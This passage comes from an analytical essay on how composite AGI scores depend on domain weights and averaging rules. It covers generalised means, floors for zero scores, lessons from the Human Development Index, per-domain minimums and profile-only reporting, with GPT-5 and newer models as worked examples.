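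DeepSeek rises because its scores are uneven across domains. It scores 8.4 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on physical tasks and 9.1 points higher on social ones, and the two models score close to each other in the other two domains. Weighting the domains equally halves the weight of the physical tasks and raises that of the social ones by about a third, which turns DeepSeek's 2.4-point deficit into a 0.4-point lead. If the weights moved gradually toward equal domains, DeepSeek would overtake GPT-5.6 Sol about 85% of the way along.

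DeepSeek's lead is also fragile because its social score depends heavily on one category, the management of shared water, soil and climate resources. DeepSeek scores 43.9 in that category, and no other model scores above 12.9. If DeepSeek had scored 12.9, it would rank fourth under equal domains. The category has only 56 items built from 11 templates, so a single successful strategy could account for much of the result. *Dual Exam* points out that the items aren't independent, that the models didn't all run under matched settings, and that the changes in rank don't establish that one model is significantly better than another. The changes do show that the theoretical warning about close rivals applies to real models.

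*Dual Exam* also ranks image and video generators as "world models", which must show how a scene looks after an action. When its eight scenarios count equally, GPT-Image-2 leads the video model MiniMax H3 by 21.7 to 17.3. But MiniMax H3 leads by 53.8 to 20.9 in the scenario about robots handling objects. Raising that scenario's weight from 12.5% to 23%, and shrinking the other seven in proportion, would put MiniMax H3 ahead overall.

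Choosing which tests to include has the same effect as choosing weights, since every test left out has a weight of zero. When Astra came out in September 2026, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, called it the best model the foundation had ever tested. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 kept first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

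### Which domains have moved since GPT-5?

These rankings don't show a newer model's domain scores, but we can identify which of GPT-5's grades are probably out of date. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) is a good starting point because it goes through the domains where GPT-5 lost points. Adam Khoja co-wrote the AGI definition with Hendrycks.

Reasoning has probably moved the most. GPT-5 lost three points there, two for induction and one for adaptation. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, rose from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro. The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, is close to what the AGI score means by adaptation: it puts a model into an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives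 AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of levels.

Astra's 99.9% comes from a setup that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard setup, which discards that reasoning so that companies' models compete on the same terms. Keeping one's own thoughts during a game seems an ordinary part of human reasoning, so the higher score is a fair basis for grading the reasoning domain. However, ARC Prize cautions that its closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the open-endedness of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The domain also includes planning and understanding other minds, so full marks for reasoning would be plausible but not certain.

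Evidence on vision is more mixed. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o (2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. The best models of 2025 did little better than guessing when judging whether videos were physically possible. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text, so perception may also have been limiting their reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that requires a model to follow what is on the screen, but Astra scored 5.6 out of 100 on the desktop tasks in *Dual Exam*. The tasks and scoring rules differ, and grading Astra's visual processing would take more than one test.

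Speed is also difficult to judge. GPT-5 was already faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic, and it lost its points on tasks that need hearing, sight or a mouse. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a clear improvement but doesn't show whether Astra is as fast as a person. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode, so a model that thinks for longer can gain points in reasoning but lose them in speed.

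In working memory, GPT-5 got full marks for text but lost marks on other parts of the ability. It scored 59.7% on MindCube, which tests memory of a space one has moved through, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o but still below the human average. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close this gap and the one in hearing, which they thought lagged mainly because the big companies had other priorities.

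In 2025, the important difference in retrieval was between companies. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that rewards a model for declining to answer instead of guessing. Anthropic's Claude models gave false answers far less often, at close to human rates. GPT-5 got none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, but a Claude model might have earned some of them at the time.

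Storage has probably moved the least. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an opinion piece from a consultancy, argues that Astra meets its definition of AGI but concedes that Astra loses what it learned when a session ends. The setup that raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score let it remember what it had tried within a game, which is closer to working memory than to storage.

Storage is hard to grade because a model can appear to remember things it hasn't stored. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a strength covers for a weakness. For example, a user can paste a week of notes into a model's context window (the text it can take into account at once), and the model will answer as if it remembered the week. This method is expensive and breaks down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a search tool can hide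 the fact that a model invents answers when relying on its own knowledge. Reynolds would therefore test each model with its aids, with weaker versions of them and with none, and score only the performance that holds up. A grader who accepted the pasted notes could give GPT-5 some points for storage, and under equal shares every ten of those points would add one point to its AGI score.

### What the same improvement is worth

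The schemes agree fairly well on GPT-5's 2025 score, but they disagree much more on how many points an improvement should add. The table shows how much GPT-5's total rises when one domain score changes and the others stay the same. Raising the retrieval score from 40 to 80 corresponds to full marks for avoiding invented facts.

| Improvement | Equal shares | Centrality prior | McGrew's *g*-loadings | Wechsler IQ | Woodcock–Johnson, fifth edition | Job performance |
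|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 70 to 100 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Visual processing, 40 to 100 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Retrieval, 40 to 80 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Storage, 0 to 100 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 11.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

If reasoning had reached human level since GPT-5 and nothing else had changed, the AGI score would have risen from 57 to 60. The score would have risen from 61 to 70 with the Wechsler weights, from about 67 to about 93 with the formula that best estimates *g*, and hardly at all with the job-performance weights.

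The first realistic rank change appears when two companies improve different abilities. Suppose one successor to GPT-5 reaches 100 in reasoning and another stops inventing facts, and both otherwise keep GPT-5's profile. With equal shares, the factual model leads 61.0 to 60.0. With the centrality prior, the reasoning model leads 68.1 to 66.7. With job-performance weights, the factual model leads again, 62.4 to 58.9. Both models are hypothetical, but the contrast is plausible because OpenAI's models invented facts more often than Anthropic's in 2025.

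Weights also affect forecasts that use the score. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers cross-posted his essay with Hiscott, he added that the latest models had made him more confident. He and Hiscott consider storage the one domain that needs a breakthrough.

How large a breakthrough a model needs in storage depends on the weights. With full marks everywhere else, it needs a storage score of more than 50 to pass 95% under equal shares, about 29 with the centrality prior, 57 with McGrew's *g*-loadings and 60 with the fifth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson. On the Wechsler weights, it could pass with a storage score of zero.

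## Should a missing ability be averaged away at all?

The Wechsler weights leave out storage, and under most other weights a missing memory lowers the score only a little. Under any weighted average, a system with 0 in storage and 100 everywhere else scores 100 minus the weight of storage, so even the 11.5% from McGrew's *g*-loadings leaves it with 88.5. To keep such a system below 50, storage would need more than half the total weight, and the score would then mostly measure storage. This effect is called compensation, because high scores in some domains make up for a low score in another.

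Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a score of 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain that has any weight. Compensation between domains becomes a problem when the threshold is lower, such as the 95% in Khoja's forecast.

A designer therefore makes separate decisions about how much each domain counts and how far a strength in one may make up for a weakness in another.

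### From the average to the minimum

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati keeps the ten equal shares and changes the averaging rule. He uses a family of formulas called generalised means:

*Mₚ* = [(*x*₁*ᵖ* + *x*₂*ᵖ* + … + *x*₁₀*ᵖ*) ÷ 10]^(1/*p*).

The exponent *p* sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. At *p* = 0 it would divide by zero, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

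| Exponent | Rule | Scores of 90 and 10 | Scores of 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary average | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 50 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 50 |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 10 | 50 |

Fourati thinks the ordinary average scores uneven systems too high and the harmonic mean scores them too low. He plots the result for every exponent from *p* = −1 (the harmonic mean) to *p* = 1 (the ordinary average) and takes the curve's average height, which he calls the area-under-the-curve score. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24.

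These results use the first published grades. GPT-5's grades in the appendix match the current table in nine domains, so its extra point must have been in working memory (50 instead of 40).

The average depends heavily on the range of exponents. GPT-5 scores 50 when *p* is 0.5, 16 when *p* is 0, and practically zero when *p* is −0.5 or lower. Almost all of its average of 24 comes from exponents above 0, and averaging only from 0 to 1 would give about 46.

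Fourati's main argument for a stricter rule is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and in engineered systems the weakest part often limits the whole. He also cites the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one ability to do well on others, as a sign that abilities reinforce each other. But this correlation doesn't show that losing one ability disables the rest. GPT-5 is a counterexample to the strictest version of the claim, since it gets full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage. How much a missing ability should lower the total therefore depends partly on the task.

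### What a score of zero does

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 scores 0 in storage, and a strict geometric mean gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of 0, hiding all the progress between them. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with one millionth. His formula defines scores from 0 to 100, but he gets the geometric mean of 16 he reports for GPT-5 only if the zeros are replaced on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-100 scale, GPT-5 would get 10.

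The constant has a large effect. The next table recalculates the scores on the same grades with three different floors.

| Floor for a domain score | GPT-4, geometric mean | GPT-4, area score | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-5, area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 out of 100 (Fourati's) | 0.2 | 7 | 16 | 24 |
| 1 out of 100 | 9 | 12 | 39 | 36 |
| 10 out of 100 | 23 | 24 | 50 | 49 |

With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's area score rises by half and its geometric mean more than doubles. Each tenfold increase in the floor raises GPT-5's geometric mean over ten domains by 26%. The same increase multiplies GPT-4's by 2.5 because GPT-4 has four zeros.

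Fourati suggests reading the constant as the smallest competence a test can detect. By that standard one millionth is far too small, because the smallest grade above zero in any domain is one point out of ten, and graders may disagree by a point.

The area score can depend heavily on how leniently a missing ability is graded. If a lenient grader gave GPT-5 a single point for storage, perhaps for remembering something from pasted notes, its ordinary average would rise from 58 to 59, but its area score would rise from 24 to about 49. Full marks in reasoning, a much bigger achievement, would raise its area score by one point. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 in storage and presents the large gain as evidence that modest progress on the weakest ability is worthwhile. But any storage score above zero would produce much of that gain.

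The same problem appears inside the domains, where the appendix also replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean. GPT-4 earned full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and none in culture, so its domain score drops from 80 to 6. With a floor of 1%, it would drop only to 40. Fourati concludes from calculations like these that even 24 is an upper bound on GPT-5's score, but the results depend as much on the choice of floor as on GPT-5's abilities.

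### Does agreement with other tests support the lower score?

Fourati defends the area score by comparing it with results on difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's area score of 24 than to its average of 58. GPT-4's area score of 7 is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks.

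This is weak evidence. A percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, so there is no reason for it to equal a percentage of human-level ability. The comparison also uses a different test for each model, and the match for GPT-5 would disappear with a floor of 1%.

ARC-AGI-2 mainly measures reasoning, while the area score is supposed to measure balance, so a model can easily improve a lot on one and little on the other. ARC-AGI-2 scores roughly tripled between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, but full marks in reasoning would have raised GPT-5's area score only from 24 to 25.

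Fourati's own second example supports the same conclusion. He applies the method to 17 published benchmark results for four models. Gemini 3 Pro gets an area score of 67, although it scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17.

That second example shows the effect of the averaging rule more clearly, because none of its results is zero and the floor plays no part. On the ordinary average of the 17 results, GPT-5.1 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 58.2 to 56.5. On the geometric mean, Claude leads by 42.3 to 39.7, mainly because of a test of understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Both averages weight the results equally, so the choice of average alone changes which model leads.

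### What a weight means in a geometric mean

In an ordinary average the weights are exchange rates between points. In a geometric mean they are exponents:

score = *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … × *x*₁₀^*w*₁₀.

The weighted geometric mean of two domain scores, 81 and 16, depends on the weights. Equal weights give 81^0.5 × 16^0.5 = 9 × 4 = 36. Putting 75% of the weight on the stronger domain gives 81^0.75 × 16^0.25 = 27 × 2 = 54, and putting 75% on the weaker one gives 81^0.25 × 16^0.75 = 3 × 8 = 24.

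Each weight now applies to proportional changes in a domain's score instead of point changes. If a domain has a weight of 10%, doubling its score raises the total by about 7%, whether the domain goes from 40 to 80 or from 1 to 2. The first few points in a neglected ability therefore raise the total much more than the same number of points added later.

The table combines two sets of weights with two averaging rules, using GPT-5's current grades and a floor of 1%.

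| Weights | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 57.0 | 38.6 |
| Centrality prior | 63.9 | 47.4 |

Changing the averaging rule moves GPT-5's score by 16 to 18 points, and changing the weights moves it by 7 to 9. The weights matter slightly more under the geometric mean, where GPT-5 benefits from the centrality prior's low weight for storage, an ability on which it scored zero. A zero lowers the geometric mean more as its weight grows, whereas it adds nothing to the ordinary average at any weight. With Fourati's much smaller floor, the centrality prior would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 15 to 25.

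### The Human Development Index after 2010

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) made this change to the HDI in 2010, when it adopted the geometric mean. UNDP's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* explains that the old formula allowed "perfect substitution across dimensions", which critics had long objected to.

The new rule lowered scores most in countries with uneven development but changed ranks only moderately. Most countries have far more even scores than AI models do. In UNDP's worked example, China has 0.847 for health, 0.589 for education and 0.584 for income, which gives a geometric mean of 0.663, compared with an ordinary average of 0.673. Switching from the ordinary average to the geometric mean lowers GPT-5's score by at least 18 points out of 100 with any floor up to 1%.

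In a related index of gender inequality, UNDP also had to deal with zeros. It counts a parliament with no women as having 0.1%, partly because a geometric mean can't include a zero and partly because women in those countries still have some political influence. UNDP also notes that with a geometric mean, the choice of minimum for each scale affects comparisons between countries, but the choice of maximum doesn't. It therefore tried to set each minimum at a natural zero, such as a life expectancy of 20 years. The AGI score has no such natural zero. A 0 in storage means that a system earned no points on tasks pitched at ordinary adults, and two systems that score 0 may still differ a good deal in that ability.

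Critics soon attacked the new index. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the index. The figure was 51 cents per person in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest ones. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

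In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion answers Francisco Rodríguez, who had defended the index. Rodríguez held that trade-offs between its components were irrelevant to the HDI, yet agreed that the old formula was flawed because its trade-offs were constant. These views are hard to reconcile, because the argument for changing the formula was about trade-offs.

Sudhir Anand objects that, under a geometric mean, a very low score in one dimension hides progress in the others. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018) gives the example of a country that scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and 0 for income. If health rises to 0.8, the ordinary average goes from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at zero. Anand also quotes Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe, with its schooling and income unchanged, would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with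 the next-lowest country. He recommends going back to the ordinary average.

Ravallion proposed replacing the HDI with an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings.

Part of this criticism is ethical and doesn't apply to AI. Anand thinks a year of life should count equally in every country, but nobody is wronged if a point of hearing counts for less in one model than in another. His objection about hidden progress does apply. GPT-5's developers could make large gains in vision and hearing and see little change in a geometric mean, as long as storage stayed near zero. A geometric mean suits someone asking whether a system is generally intelligent yet, but it would frustrate someone tracking yearly progress.

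### A minimum level in every domain

A simpler remedy is to keep the average unchanged and add a condition. An evaluator could require an average of 95 and at least 80 in every domain before calling a system AGI. A model that scored 50 in storage would then fail regardless of its other scores, and the evaluator would not have to choose an exponent or a floor.

The evaluator would have to justify setting the minimum at 80, and a system could fail with 79. Grading errors also add up across domains. If each of the ten domain tests had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a system that deserved to pass, that system would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. Repeated testing would help, as would a lower minimum for domains that are hard to grade.

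UNDP's poverty index uses a more forgiving threshold. It checks each household against ten indicators, such as clean water and schooling, and counts the household as poor if its weighted failures reach about a third of the total. An evaluator could count failed domains in the same way, but a rule that tolerates two or three failures would pass the system that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, which has full marks almost everywhere and no memory. To exclude that system, a single failure would have to disqualify it.

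### A profile with no total

An evaluator can also publish the profile of scores without combining them into a total. Google DeepMind proposes something close to this in its cognitive framework. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) divides thinking into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. It gives a system a score in each faculty and never adds the scores together.

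They also propose comparing systems with a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, rather than with one well-educated adult. People and systems would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. A system's result in a faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

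Burnell and colleagues then describe patterns a profile might show. A system below the median person in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties is likely to do well on many such tasks. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They want further checks before drawing conclusions from such a result, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

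The middle pattern is a minimum rule, and it is stricter than it sounds because few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. If every pair correlated at 0.5, roughly as broad abilities do, one in eleven would be. A system that passed would therefore have more even abilities than most of the people it was compared with, so it would not resemble the median person. This is still a reasonable demand to make of a machine.

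The framework is still a plan. Its published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests leave large gaps. Google's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), invited the public to compete for $200,000 in prizes by designing tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps, including learning and attention. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed across all the faculties rather than count it as a separate one, because it depends partly on hardware. They also say that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work, which anyone would want to know before setting weights or minimums.

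### The case for one number

A profile makes some ordinary questions hard to answer. Khoja could forecast when a model would pass 95% because the score is a single number, but forecasting ten percentiles would take ten forecasts and some view of how they are related. Companies could also choose which faculty to advertise. And if a framework's designers don't publish a total, other people will make one, probably with less thought about the weights. Jolakoski and colleagues have already grouped the ten domains into two for their own purposes.

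Unlike its stricter alternatives, the ordinary average splits into a separate contribution from each component, an advantage Anand stresses for the HDI. Readers can see how much of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 comes from reasoning, or how much of GPT-5's remaining gap comes from storage. A geometric mean doesn't split this way, because the effect of each domain depends on the other nine.

Fourati acknowledges that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence, and he recommends publishing the ordinary average next to a stricter score. A profile of domain scores still involves averaging, because strong results can offset weak ones within a domain, as they do in GPT-5's 60 for auditory processing. A report without any averaging would list 47 separate grades for every system.
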